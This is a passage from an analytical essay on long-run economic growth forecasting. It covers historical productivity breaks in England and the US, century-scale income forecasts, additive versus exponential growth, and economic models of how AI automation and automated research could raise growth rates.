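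The date also depends on assuming exactly one shift between 1550 and 1800, so the exercise doesn't test whether growth jumped or accelerated gradually. In the simplest version, productivity grew by 3.2% per decade in 1600–1640, 4.2% in 1640–1680 and 4.5% in 1680–1810, which looks rather gradual. The estimate of zero growth before 1600 doesn't rule out earlier acceleration either. Kremer's population figures imply productivity growth of about 0.4% per decade between 1200 and 1500, which is well within the estimate's margin of error.

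How much growth rose after 1810 depends heavily on the version of the model. These are average rates per decade, with 95% ranges in brackets:

| Version | Before 1600 | 1600–1810 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% (−1 to 2) | 4% (2 to 9) | 19% (17 to 22) |
| With capital | 0% (−1 to 1) | 3% (1 to 5) | 16% (11 to 20) |
| With capital, and land becoming less important after 1760 (preferred) | 0% (−1 to 1) | 2% (1 to 4) | 5% (3 to 8) |

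Coal made energy much less dependent on land, and energy use in England and Wales rose from 231 petajoules in 1750 to 1,835 in 1850. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that the exponent on land fell from 0.54 to 0.29 between 1760 and 1860, because rents rose only modestly while labour and capital grew rapidly. Since land held the economy back less, a smaller increase in productivity can explain, in their model, why wages rose despite a fast-growing population.

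In the preferred version, therefore, much of the industrial acceleration came from the removal of a bottleneck, and the ranges for productivity growth before and after 1810 overlap slightly. Output still accelerated sharply, so a forecaster looking for the next such change should watch for a scarce input becoming less important as well as for faster invention.

The model also explains how a long period of prosperity could end without leading to modern growth. Population responded to wages in the Malthusian way, but very slowly. After a plague, half the lost population took between 116 and 354 years to return, depending on whether the number of days worked could vary. With variable working days, productivity growth of only 3% per decade would eventually double wages. If that growth stopped, wages would take centuries to fall back. High incomes in ancient Rome or Song China are therefore weak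 evidence that growth was about to take off.

### British output per person

Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, study the same period with a different measure, GDP per person. The annual estimates they use run from 1270 to 1913 and cover England until 1700, then Britain, and the United Kingdom after 1870. They fit a series of straight trend lines to the logarithm of GDP per person, with a permanent 36% step up at the Black Death.

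| Period | Trend growth per year | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1270–1663, apart from the Black Death | 0.03% | 0.00–0.06% |
| 1663–1707 | 0.84% | 0.68–1.00% |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27% | 0.21–0.33% |
| 1822–1913 | 1.03% | 0.97–1.09% |

Both studies find almost no growth before the 17th century, a first acceleration well before the factories and a larger one in the 19th century. Their agreement is reassuring because the two teams use data from different sources and make opposite assumptions about shocks. Bouscasse and colleagues allow some shocks to change productivity permanently, whereas Crafts and Mills argue that output soon returned to its trend after most shocks. A standard test suggests that shocks after 1663 were permanent when Crafts and Mills ignore the breaks in 1707 and 1822, but it rejects that conclusion for each period when they include the breaks. A few changes in trend can therefore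 look like a long series of permanent shocks, so a researcher has to make an assumption about one before testing for the other.

The studies disagree about what happened between the two accelerations. Crafts and Mills find that growth fell by two-thirds after 1707. Bouscasse and colleagues allow only one change before 1810, so they could not have found a burst followed by a slowdown.

Crafts and Mills chose their break dates by eye, guided by the historians who built the series, and then checked that nearby dates fitted less well. They thought automatic methods for finding breaks were still too unproven for data in which each year's deviation from trend affects the next. An earlier study by David Greasley and colleagues imposed two breaks on data from 1270 to 2011 and put them in 1582 and 1853. The dates also depend on the measure. Crafts and Mills put the industrial acceleration in 1781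 for total GDP, about forty years earlier than for GDP per person.

The narrow ranges in Crafts and Mills's table depend on assuming that the trend is a few straight lines. They also tried a flexible trend that can bend at any time. Its growth rate had a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, and no two periods differed significantly by the usual standard, not even those before and after the industrial revolution. They reasonably reject the flexible trend as a basis for comparing periods, but the contrast shows how much of the table's apparent precision comes from assuming straight lines.

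### How late the American changes showed up

American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, has alternated between fast and slow growth. It grew by an average of 2.9% a year from 1947 to 1972, 1.5% from 1973 to 1996, 2.9% over the next ten years, and 1.6% from then until 2022, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025).

The analysis uses a two-regime model that Kahn and Rich (2003) developed in *Tracking the New Economy*, during the debate about the computer boom. In growth theory, wages and consumption should follow productivity in the long run, so the model estimates a trend that all three share. Kahn and Rich found that productivity data alone were not enough to identify a change of regime. In the current version, the two regimes have trends of 1.3% and 3.0%.

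To see how quickly the model would have noticed past changes, the Cleveland Fed's researchers reran it on the data as published each August:

| Change in trend | Date with hindsight | First clear sign | Close to the final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | 1973 | not tested | not tested |
| Faster | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
| Slower | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |

A delay of about two years is good for such noisy data, though longer than the one quarter that Kahn and Rich originally claimed for the 1990s. The test for 2005 is more convincing than the one for 1997, because Kahn and Rich designed the model after the 1990s acceleration was visible. Nobody had such a model in 1973, and policymakers seem to have been slow to recognise the slowdown that began then. Many economists think this contributed to the inflation of the 1970s.

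The model has also given false alarms, mostly around major turning points such as the 2007–2009 recession. It moved towards the fast regime during the pandemic, when employment swung sharply, and back by 2022.

Professional forecasters did worse. *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (Kishor, 2026) shows that their median ten-year forecast of productivity growth stayed at 1.5% from 1992 until 2000. It reached 2.5% by 2004, just as the boom was ending, and was down to 1.3% by 2023. Some of the delay was due to the data. Productivity growth in 1996 was first officially estimated at 0.8% and later revised to 2.7%, so no statistical method could have detected the acceleration from the initial figures.

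### What the 2026 figures show

Revisions have affected recent estimates too. In August 2024 the Cleveland Fed's model still pointed to slow growth. That autumn, revisions to the national accounts raised estimated productivity growth since 2019 by about 0.2 percentage points a year, and raised wages and consumption by more. With the revised data and another quarter of observations, the model's probability of the fast-growth regime rose to 41%.

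The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) applies a similar model to data up to the end of 2025. It gives a 57% probability of the fast regime based on labour productivity, but only 21% based on total factor productivity (TFP), which also accounts for the machines and software workers use. The gap suggests that recent gains have come mainly from heavy investment, much of it in AI, and less from using all inputs more efficiently. A similar gap opened in the mid-1990s. When rerun on data ending in 1997, the model showed both probabilities rising, with a stronger signal from labour productivity, but neither was conclusive. This comparison gives some reason for optimism, but it relies on one earlier boom.

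Growth has been erratic since then. At annual rates, productivity rose 0.3% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and 1.4% in the second, according to the first estimate in Newsroom America. For the third quarter, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs, Third Quarter 2026, Revised* (2026) gives 4.9%, up from a first estimate of 3.6%. Productivity grew 2.4% over the year to that quarter.

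Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947. This rate is also near the midpoint between the two regimes in the Cleveland Fed's model, which helps explain why such models do not clearly assign the period to either regime.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson is more optimistic. In Fortune (2026), he estimates productivity growth of about 2.7% in 2025 and argues that businesses are starting to benefit from their earlier investment in AI, though he says several more periods of strong growth are needed to confirm a trend. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that a small set of industries accounts for most of the gains since late 2022. Industries that use more AI have had faster productivity growth, but AI adoption explains little of the overall change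 so far. The data are therefore consistent with the start of another boom like that of the 1990s, but they show no growth outside the postwar range.

### How long a change takes to detect

A simple calculation shows why small changes take so long to confirm. Suppose that growth has averaged 2% a year, with independent yearly noise that has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and then rises permanently. After n years, the standard error of average growth is 2/√n. A one-sided test at the 5% level detects the rise if the average is more than 1.645 standard errors above 2%. Half the time, the average will be at least as high as the new rate, so the test has an even chance of success after

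n = (1.645 × 2 / rise in growth)²

For a rise of one percentage point, this is 3.29², or about 11 years. The table rounds up to whole years:

| New growth rate | Years for a 50% chance of detection | Years for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 44 | 99 |
| 3% | 11 | 25 |
| 4% | 3 | 7 |
| 5% | 2 | 3 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 |

If growth rises to 10%, the first year's figure passes the test about 99% of the time. The waiting time is inversely proportional to the square of the rise in growth, so doubling the rise cuts the wait to a quarter.

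The calculation makes a change look easier to detect than it is, because it assumes that the analyst knows the old average, the size of the noise and the date when the change began. An analyst who has to search for the date needs stronger evidence. Repeating the test every year for 11 years would also raise the chance of a false alarm from 5% to more than 15%.

By the same formula, a rise from 1.3% to 3.0% would take about four years to detect. Kahn and Rich's model took about two years in the 1990s, partly because wages and consumption add information and partly because the model allowed only two possible trends.

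Explosive growth would therefore be obvious almost as soon as it began. A slow acceleration would be much harder to notice, since growth could rise from 2% to 3% and beyond before a test confirmed the first increase. The lack of a clear break in today's data is strong evidence that explosive growth has not started, but weak evidence about whether a smaller acceleration has.

### Regimes that have never occurred

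A regime-switching model can quickly detect a return to a past state, but it forecasts poorly when growth enters a new one. In the earlier example, with a 20% probability of the fast state, a year of 10% growth would raise that probability to 89%. But the forecast for the following year would be only 2.8%, because the model has no state in which growth averages more than 3.0%. Even after ten such years, the forecast would stay below 3.0% unless someone re-estimated the model.

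A modeller could add a third regime with average growth of 10% or 30%. American productivity data since 1947 contain no such regime, so the model fits best if the chance of entering it is zero. Any higher chance comes from the modeller's prior. Sevilla and Erdil's formula, with its one imaginary event, would give a 48% chance of entering the regime by 2100 after 79 years without it. If the record instead covered the 12,000 years since farming began, the chance would be 0.6%. The three switches between regimes with average growth of 1.3% and 3.0% do not narrow this range.

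Tests for structural breaks let the average growth rate after a break take any value, so they could identify an unprecedented regime once it had lasted long enough. But they only describe breaks within the record and don't model when the next one will come. Applied to English data up to 1600, either method might have found a single regime with no growth, and neither would have given a probability for the growth that followed.

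Common ways of handling outliers could also hide the first signs of a new growth regime. The Cleveland Fed's researchers estimated their model only on data up to 2019 because the swings during the pandemic were extreme. That was sensible for a temporary shock, but if growth rose to 10%, the first few quarters would look like outliers too.

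## Century-long forecasts fitted to modern growth data

Carbon dioxide emitted today will still be warming the planet long after 2100, so economists who put a price on the damage need income forecasts for a century or more. They fit these forecasts to national accounts since about 1900, which are far better than any figures for the farming era. The best-known forecast puts average growth in world income per person at roughly 1% to 3% a year. It gives explosive growth almost no probability, mostly because of an assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

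### A common trend that drifts

Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-Run Growth Dynamics*, use data on GDP per person from 1900 to 2017 for 113 countries with 97% of the world's population. At most 52 of these countries have data before 1950. They first smooth out fluctuations shorter than about 15 years, such as recessions, reducing 118 annual figures to 17 numbers that describe a country's long-run path.

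The logarithm of each country's income per person is f + c, where f is a trend common to the whole world and c is the country's position relative to that trend. Each c drifts back towards a shared average, but a typical gap takes about 230 years to halve. Estimating all the countries together helps avoid implausible forecasts. When Müller and colleagues forecast each country from its own data alone, they predict that South Korea will be more than six times as rich as the United States in a century.

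The common trend matters most for the long run. Over the sample period, Müller and colleagues tie it to average income in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It grows each year by m plus noise, and m itself moves slowly:

m this year = μ + ρ·(m last year − μ) + shock

Here μ is the very long-run average growth rate and ρ is just below 1, so booms and slowdowns fade with a half-life of 50 to 150 years. If μ is 1.9%, m is now 1.4%, and the half-life is 100 years, then m should recover to about 1.55% in 50 years and 1.65% in 100, unless new shocks move it.

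For any given set of parameters, average growth over the next 50 or 100 years follows a normal curve, the familiar bell shape. Müller and colleagues average these curves over many sets of parameters, giving more weight to those that fit the data and their prior assumptions better. The ranges below therefore include uncertainty about the parameters as well as about future shocks. They have a 67% chance of containing actual growth in income per person:

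| | Next 50 years: median | 67% range | Next 100 years: median | 67% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 2.05% | 1.03–3.00% | 2.04% | 1.06–2.96% |
| OECD | 1.69% | 0.74–2.62% | 1.73% | 0.79–2.62% |
| Other countries | 2.13% | 1.05–3.11% | 2.10% | 1.11–3.04% |

Under the world range, the average person would be about 3 to 19 times as rich in a century as today. The range is hardly narrower at 100 years than at 50 because ordinary shocks average out over a century but drift in m does not.

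The forecast's weak point is its assumption about how much m drifts. Müller and colleagues assumed that the long-run standard deviation of m was between 0.1 and 2 percentage points, most likely about 1, and 118 years of data barely changed that estimate. Halving the assumed values narrows the 100-year world range to 1.45–2.87%, while raising them by half widens it to 0.69–3.11%. They acknowledge that others might reasonably choose different values.

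They also tested the model by forecasting from 1977, 1987 and 1997. Over the following 20 to 40 years, growth in the common trend always landed between the 20th and 41st percentiles of the forecast. These results are acceptable, though consistently below the median forecast, but the six forecasts overlap heavily. The 1977 forecasts for individual countries were too optimistic, and about half the countries ended up in the bottom quarter of their predicted ranges. Because these tests cover at most 40 years, they don't show how well the model forecasts a whole century.

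Rennert, Prest and colleagues (2021) censored the model's raw growth paths before using them to estimate climate damage in *The Social Cost of Carbon*, so the extremes in that paper don't come purely from the model. In slides on the project, Rennert (2021) reports that long-run growth above 4% or near zero is highly unlikely but possible, according to both the model and a panel of experts.

### Equal amounts instead of equal percentages

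Müller and colleagues assume, like nearly all growth economists, that growth is a percentage of what already exists. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, argues that TFP instead rises by about the same amount each year. This table follows both rules for the 74 years from 2026 to 2100, starting from a TFP of 1:

| Years from now | Adding 0.02 a year | Growth rate | Compounding at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
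| 0 | 1.00 | 2.0% | 1.00 |
| 25 | 1.50 | 1.3% | 1.64 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 1.0% | 2.69 |
| 74 | 2.48 | 0.8% | 4.33 |

Output per hour rises faster than TFP because better technology also makes it worthwhile to install more machines. If capital earns a third of income, output per hour eventually rises in proportion to TFP raised to the power 1.5. Output per hour would then be 3.9 times its starting level on the additive path and 9 times on the exponential one.

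Philippon begins with American TFP after the Second World War. With its 1947 level set to 1, TFP has risen by about 0.025 a year, so its growth rate fell from 2.5% to about 1% after 60 years. An exponential curve fitted to 1947–1983 is far too high by 2019, while a straight line fitted to the same years stays close to the data. On this view, the productivity slowdown that has puzzled economists since the 1970s is the expected result of linear growth.

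A slowdown could also occur by chance in an economy whose underlying growth is exponential. Philippon simulated 5,000 such economies. The additive model beat the exponential one by as much as it does in the real data in only 2% of all the simulations, and in 4% of those with a slowdown.

The two rules give quite different forecasts even for 2060. With a constant population, Philippon's median additive forecast puts American GDP at 1.59 times its 2020 level, with a range of 1.42 to 1.76. The median exponential forecast is twice its 2020 level, with a range of 1.6 to 2.6. These medians correspond to growth of 1.2% and 1.8% a year, both well within Müller and colleagues' 67% range of 0.6% to 2.7% for the United States over 50 years.

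### The Bayesian comparison

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, compare the two rules more formally on American data from 1890 to 2022, leaving out 1942–1946. The yearly amount in one model and the yearly percentage in the other can both drift at random. The comparison works like this:

1. For each year, estimate the current trend from the data up to that year and calculate a probability distribution for TFP ten years later.
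2. Record the logarithm of the probability density that each model gave to the actual outcome.
3. Add up these scores for each model and take the difference.
4. Use the difference to update an initial belief of 90% in the exponential model and 10% in the additive one.

Under the textbook rule, a lead of 3 in the total score multiplies the odds by e³, or about 20. This would raise the additive model's probability from 10% to 69%. Jones and colleagues think that a lead of 3 can easily arise by chance, and that assuming normal errors exaggerates how decisive it is. They therefore count only a quarter of the lead, which raises the probability from 10% to 19%.

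Even with this handicap, the additive model does better. Its weight stays near 10% until the 1970s and then climbs to almost 100%, apart from a short dip in the 2000s. Its typical ten-year error is 0.26, compared with 0.40 for the exponential model, on a scale where TFP in 1890 is 1. It also has the smaller error in 22 of 23 countries. (The exception is Ireland according to the text, but Greece according to the table of errors.) The result for China is ambiguous, because Chinese TFP went from stagnation to rapid growth around 1980 and its growth sped up again after 2000.

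This is good evidence against projecting a postwar percentage growth rate forward, but weaker evidence that growth is strictly additive. Most of the American result comes from a single slowdown that began around 1970. Many of the other countries were catching up with the United States after 1950, and catch-up growth slows as the gap closes, regardless of how the frontier grows. Jones and colleagues also concede that they could not reject a model between additive and exponential growth, in which the yearly gain rises with the level of TFP but less than proportionally.

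### Breaks in 1650, 1830 and 1930

A straight line fits TFP only between breaks in its trend. Philippon extends the record back to 1550, using Britain as the technological frontier until 1930 and the United States afterwards. The early figures are British GDP per person raised to the power of two-thirds, which measures TFP only under what Philippon calls "heroic" assumptions that hours worked per person and capital's share of income never changed.

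| Period | Yearly gain (1930 level = 1) | Growth rate at start | Growth rate at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1550–1650 | about 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1650–1830 | 0.001 | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.005 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 1930–2020 | 0.042 | 4.2% | 0.9% |

Growth slows within each period, then jumps to a higher rate than before. Philippon attributes the jumps to general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that improve a large part of the economy. The date of the first jump is fairly close to 1600, when Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that English productivity growth began.

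The last jump, a ninefold rise in the yearly gain in 1930, is probably exaggerated because Philippon switches from British to American data in that year. Jones and colleagues estimate that in the American series alone the gain rose from about 0.02 to about 0.07, a factor of three and a half. The break itself still looks real, since a standard test on American data finds one in 1933 and no other between 1890 and 2019.

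Philippon's suggested model gives each year at most a 1% probability of a new break. At 1%, the chance of at least one by 2100 is 52%. A break would set a new yearly gain in TFP, equal to a percentage of TFP at the time. That percentage was 0.35%, 0.94% and 4.4% at the three past breaks. Even if the largest were repeated, output per hour would grow by about 6.6% a year once investment had caught up, and the rate would then start to fall. Without another break, the growth rate falls slowly towards zero, although incomes keep rising forever.

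### When the number of researchers stops growing

The additive forecast may even be too optimistic, because it assumes the yearly gain will stay the same size. American research effort grew many times over during the 20th century, while the yearly gain stayed roughly constant after 1930. Philippon acknowledges that additive growth does not necessarily explain why. If it took ever more researchers to produce the same gain, the gain will shrink when their number stops rising. Liu and McKibbin's *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy* (2025) also finds general agreement that growth in world income per person will keep slowing, because of ageing, slower technological progress, weaker investment and stagnating education.

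In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Charles Jones (2022) asks what happens if population shrinks rather than levels off. Women in high-income countries have about 1.7 children on average, but a stable population requires slightly more than two. Two is not a special number from a family's point of view, so Jones sees no reason why fertility should settle there.

His simplest model of this kind uses the semi-endogenous equation that Davidson relies on, with knowledge in place of technology and the whole population in place of researchers, because everyone contributes ideas. λ has the same meaning as before, and β is Jones's name for 1 − φ, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Income per person is proportional to knowledge, and population falls by a fixed percentage η every year. If income starts out growing at a rate g, it eventually stops at

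(1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β)

times its starting level. With g and η both at 1%, λ at 1 and β at 3, that is the cube root of 4, or 1.59. Another plausible pair of values, λ = 0.75 and β = 2, gives 1.91. If ideas did not get harder to find at all, income would still stop, at 2.7 times its starting level.

By Jones's formula, knowledge gets halfway to its final level in 49 years with the first pair of values and 73 with the second. (The 85 to 133 years he gives match a population decline of 0.5% a year, not 1%.)

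Running the same equation for 74 years, with λ = 1, β = 3 and initial growth of 1%, shows how much of the slowdown comes from falling population:

| Population | Growth in year 74 | Income in year 74 (start = 1) | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 1% a year | 0.49% | 1.62 | Growth settles at 0.33% |
| Stays constant | 0.31% | 1.48 | Growth fades, income keeps rising |
| Falls 1% a year | 0.19% | 1.37 | Income stops at 1.59 |

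Growth at least halves in all three cases, mainly because ideas get harder to find. Population decline has a modest effect by year 74 and a decisive effect later. The UN expects population to peak only in the 2080s, so population decline could explain little of any slowdown before 2100, although the end of population growth would matter sooner.

Jones's result holds only if the population keeps declining indefinitely. The model also leaves out machines and education, and it assumes that nobody forgets anything. If knowledge decayed, incomes would eventually fall. Jones says the result is not a forecast and names three ways it could be avoided: AI could produce ideas in place of people, deaths could fall far enough to offset low fertility, or groups with large families could come to dominate the population. Policy could also raise fertility, but in one version of the model it must do so before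 productivity growth drops below about 0.1% a year. After that, so few new ideas appear that the population dwindles even under the best policy.

### Why normal errors exclude an explosion

In Müller and colleagues' model, trend growth m is normally distributed around its average, with a standard deviation of at most 2 percentage points. Growth of 30% a year is about 26 points on the model's logarithmic scale. If average growth is 2%, m would have to be 12 standard deviations above average to reach that rate, which has a probability of roughly 10^−33 in any given year. Explosive growth is no more likely in the additive model, where the yearly gain drifts so little that reaching explosive growth by 2100 would take a drift of more than 30 standard deviations.

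The usual justification for a normal curve is that the sum of many small, independent shocks tends towards a normal distribution. This works well for recessions, harvests and oil prices, but not for a change that comes once in a century or two and is larger than everything else in the record, because there are too few such changes to average out.

A fat-tailed curve looks much the same in the middle but makes extreme values far more likely. Both curves below have a centre of 2% and a 67% range of 1% to 3%, close to Müller and colleagues' 50-year forecast for the world. The fat-tailed one is a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

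| Average growth over 50 years | Chance with a normal curve | Chance with a fat-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|
| Above 3% | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| Above 5% | 0.17% | 2.0% |
| Above 10% | 3 × 10^−15 | 0.13% |

Thirty-four years of 2% growth followed by 16 years of 30% growth would average roughly 10% a year. The fat-tailed curve gives such an average a probability of 0.13%, hundreds of billions of times higher than the 3 × 10^−15 from the other curve. The data cover 118 years, which contain only two separate 50-year periods, too few to tell which curve is right. The 0.13% is no better founded than the 3 × 10^−15, because it comes from the choice of three degrees of freedom. The same curve gives an equal chance of incomes shrinking by 6% a year for half a century.

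A century of data is nearly as uninformative about how often breaks occur. If the chance of a break is 1% a year, a 118-year record has a 31% chance of containing none, and at 0.5% a year that rises to 55%. The American record since 1890 contains one large break, which neither the additive nor the exponential model predicted. Adding 0.02 a year from 1890 would have put American TFP at 3.6 in 2020, but it was about 8.

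## What growth models predict if AI can do most work

Forecasts fitted to modern growth data give explosive growth almost no chance, partly because they include nothing that could cause it. Growth models of AI include a possible cause, which is that machines could do people's work. Extra output can be used to build more machines, just as it once led to more people, until richer families began having fewer children. If machines could replace workers, the economy could expand as fast as it could build machines. The models differ in how much work they assume will stay human and how quickly machines will take over the rest. Depending on these assumptions, the predicted increase in growth ranges from a fraction of a percentage point to infinity.

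### Output without workers

In standard growth models, adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains, because each worker can use only so many machines. That limit disappears if the machines need no workers. Twice as many machines then produce twice as much, so

Y = AK

where Y is output, K is capital such as machines, buildings and software, and A is the output that each unit of capital produces in a year. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output and a share δ of its capital wears out each year, capital grows by sAK − δK. Dividing by K gives its growth rate:

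sA − δ

Output grows at this rate plus the growth rate of A. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume that the present economy invests 20% of its output, loses 5% of its capital a year and has capital worth 2.5 years of output, so A is 0.4. With those values, an economy without workers would grow by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year, no faster than the world economy today.

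Full automation therefore leads to explosive growth only if something else changes too. For growth to reach 30% a year, the economy would have to invest 87.5% of its output, or A would have to rise to 1.75, which means capital would produce its own value in seven months instead of two and a half years. A steady rise in A would eventually push growth past 30%, after about 72 years if A rose by 2% a year and after about 12 if it rose by 10%.

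Trammell and Korinek review such models and conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise growth even without automated research. Their conclusion is plausible if an AI system or robot can earn back its cost much faster than today's mix of houses, roads and factories does. But past technologies provide no precedent for a sustained rise in A, the productivity of capital. *Equations of Motion for an Economy* (2026) finds that in 75 years of American data, electrification, computers and the internet made capital cheaper but did not make a dollar of capital more productive. It estimates that if new capital became 1% more productive each year, the growth rate would nearly double within about 13 years. If AI brings such an improvement, it should show up in national accounts fairly soon.

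Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, give three reasons why AI might raise growth about tenfold. An AI workforce can grow with output, it can grow very quickly, and automating many tasks quickly would itself raise output sharply. They examine nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people intend, and find none decisive. They still think high confidence is unwarranted, because nobody knows how strictly governments will regulate AI or how much scarce land, energy and capital will limit production.

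### Machines that do research

A can rise much faster if AI also does research. In the semi-endogenous equation, the growth rate of A is proportional to R^λ / A^β. Here R is research effort, λ again measures how much extra effort adds, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of A rises when λ times the growth rate of R exceeds β times the growth rate of A.

Human research effort can grow only as fast as the research workforce. With AI researchers, better technology also increases the effort. If each 1% improvement in technology raises research effort by m%, progress accelerates when

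λm / β > 1

With Bloom's figures, λ = 1 and β = 3.1, m must be greater than 3.1.

The simplest loop involves only software. On a fixed stock of computers, AI software that is 1% more efficient can run 1% more copies of itself, so m is 1 and progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β. The economy-wide estimates put λ far below β, though ideas for better AI software might not get harder to find at the same rate as ideas in general. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that this loop alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%. It gives about 65% for a loop in which AI designs better chips and 80% for one in which AI helps to produce more of them. These figures are judgements, but their order makes sense because building more chips does not depend on finding ideas.

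Higher output can also pay for more research. Suppose that machines do all production and all research, that research receives a fixed share of output, and that λ is 1. Research effort then grows as fast as output, and progress speeds up as long as

growth rate of A < (sA − δ) / (β − 1)

With capital growing by 3% a year and β at 3.1, the limit is 1.4% a year. The limit also rises with A. If A doubled to 0.8, capital would grow by 11% a year and the limit would be 5.2%. In this model, growth therefore explodes eventually, however quickly ideas get harder to find. But if A starts at 0.4 and initially grows by 1% a year, output growth takes more than fifty years to pass 30%.

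*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of feedback. In the model, advances in one research field help the others, and higher output funds more research in all of them. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, output becomes infinite within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors.

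The estimates of six years and more than fifty differ largely because they start from different rates of technological progress. AI technology has been improving much faster than technology in general, so starting from AI's own trend gives a much earlier date. The whole economy will follow that trend only if the work still done by humans does not hold it back.

### When some tasks stay human

As one part of a production process gets cheaper, each further fall in its cost helps less if the other parts stay the same. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, its relative use rises by about σ%. When σ is below 1, the cheaper task takes up a shrinking share of spending, and total output depends increasingly on the tasks that did not get cheaper.

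The formula is simplest when σ is 0.5. Let h be the share of tasks, weighted by cost, that stay human, and measure everything relative to its present level. If H is the output of the human tasks and M is the output of the automated ones, then

1/Y = h/H + (1 − h)/M

If people still do 10% of tasks and machines do ten times as much of everything else, 1/Y is 0.1 + 0.9/10, where Y is output relative to its starting level, so output rises 5.3-fold. If machines do a hundred times as much, output rises 9.2-fold. If they do an unlimited amount, the second term falls to zero and output rises tenfold, which is 12% growth a year if spread over 20 years. If people still do half of all tasks, even unlimited machine work only doubles output, which is 3.5% growth a year over the same period.

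For other elasticities, unlimited automation multiplies output by (1/h)^(σ/(1−σ)):

| Tasks that stay human | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times (1.5% a year) | 2 times (3.5%) | 8 times (11%) |
| 10% | 2.7 times (5.1% a year) | 10 times (12%) | 1,000 times (41%) |

The growth rates assume that the whole change takes 20 years. At a σ of 1 or more, unlimited automation of even one task would make output infinite.

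Jones and Tonetti use this formula to show how little some impressive kinds of automation might add to GDP. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5. If AI did all the work that people can do at a computer, which they take to be a third of GDP, GDP would rise by 19% with their preferred σ of 0.3 (they give 18%).

These limits assume that the amount of human work in the remaining tasks stays the same, but workers who lose their jobs to machines could move into those tasks. If people did all the work at the start and those in the automated 90% of tasks were equally good at the remaining 10%, H would also rise tenfold. Output would then rise a hundredfold, or 26% a year over 20 years. If people kept half of the tasks instead, output would rise fourfold, or 7% a year. Retraining would take time, and many displaced workers would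 be worse at the new work, so the likely gain is between the original limits and these higher figures.

In either case, the gain happens only once. After machines are doing all the work they can, growth falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work. Jones and Tonetti assume this rate is 0.5% a year.

Computers are the best historical evidence for a low σ. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), citing an article by Charles Jones, reports that a desktop machine has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet American growth stayed near 2%. A chart in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) shows information technology at only about 3% to 4.5% of value added since 1985. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, its fall in price should have made it a much larger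 part of the economy. But past computers could not do most of what workers do, so this evidence may not apply to AI that can.

### Acemoglu's low estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American TFP by no more than 0.71% over ten years, or 0.07% a year. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, sets out the inputs:

1. AI can affect 20% of tasks.
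2. Within ten years, firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI saves an average of 27% of labour costs on each of these tasks.

Multiplying 4.6% by 27% gives 1.24%. Labour is a little over half of total costs, so the gain falls to 0.71%. Acemoglu lowers this to 0.53% because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

The method is sound. Under most theories of growth, a cost saving in a small part of the economy raises overall productivity by roughly the saving times that part's share of total costs. The inputs are more open to dispute. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with their own reading of the evidence and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times as much.

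Applying Acemoglu's estimate to more tasks would not by itself produce explosive growth. If AI saved 27% of labour costs on every task in the economy, TFP would rise by about 15% over the decade, or 1.4% a year. A much larger effect would require AI to do the work almost for free, or to speed up research. Acemoglu's formula leaves out faster research and entirely new products, and it holds AI's abilities roughly where they were in 2024. His estimate is reasonable for the savings from using that generation of AI in existing jobs, but it was not designed to predict what happens if AI can do most work.

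### Weak links and a slow explosion

Jones and Tonetti combined the research loop and the human bottleneck in one model and calibrated it to historical US data. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate how automated each one was in different years, then combined the answers with national accounts. They estimate that machines in private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have. They also estimate that if firms had automated nothing new after 1950, at least 87% of later TFP growth would have been lost.

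The minimum gap falls from 3.6 points to 0.1 if automation was really only half as fast as ChatGPT reported. The share of TFP growth lost is more robust, but it still ranges from 57% to over 100% as σ varies between 0.1 and 0.5.

The model's condition for an explosion has the same form as λm/β. Jones and Tonetti set λ to 1 and β to 3. In their main version, a 1% increase in knowledge makes people 0.5% better at their tasks and machines 4.13% better. Capital's share of income settles at about 36%, or 0.57 times labour's share, and this ratio determines how strongly better machines feed back into research:

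(0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13) / 3 = 0.95

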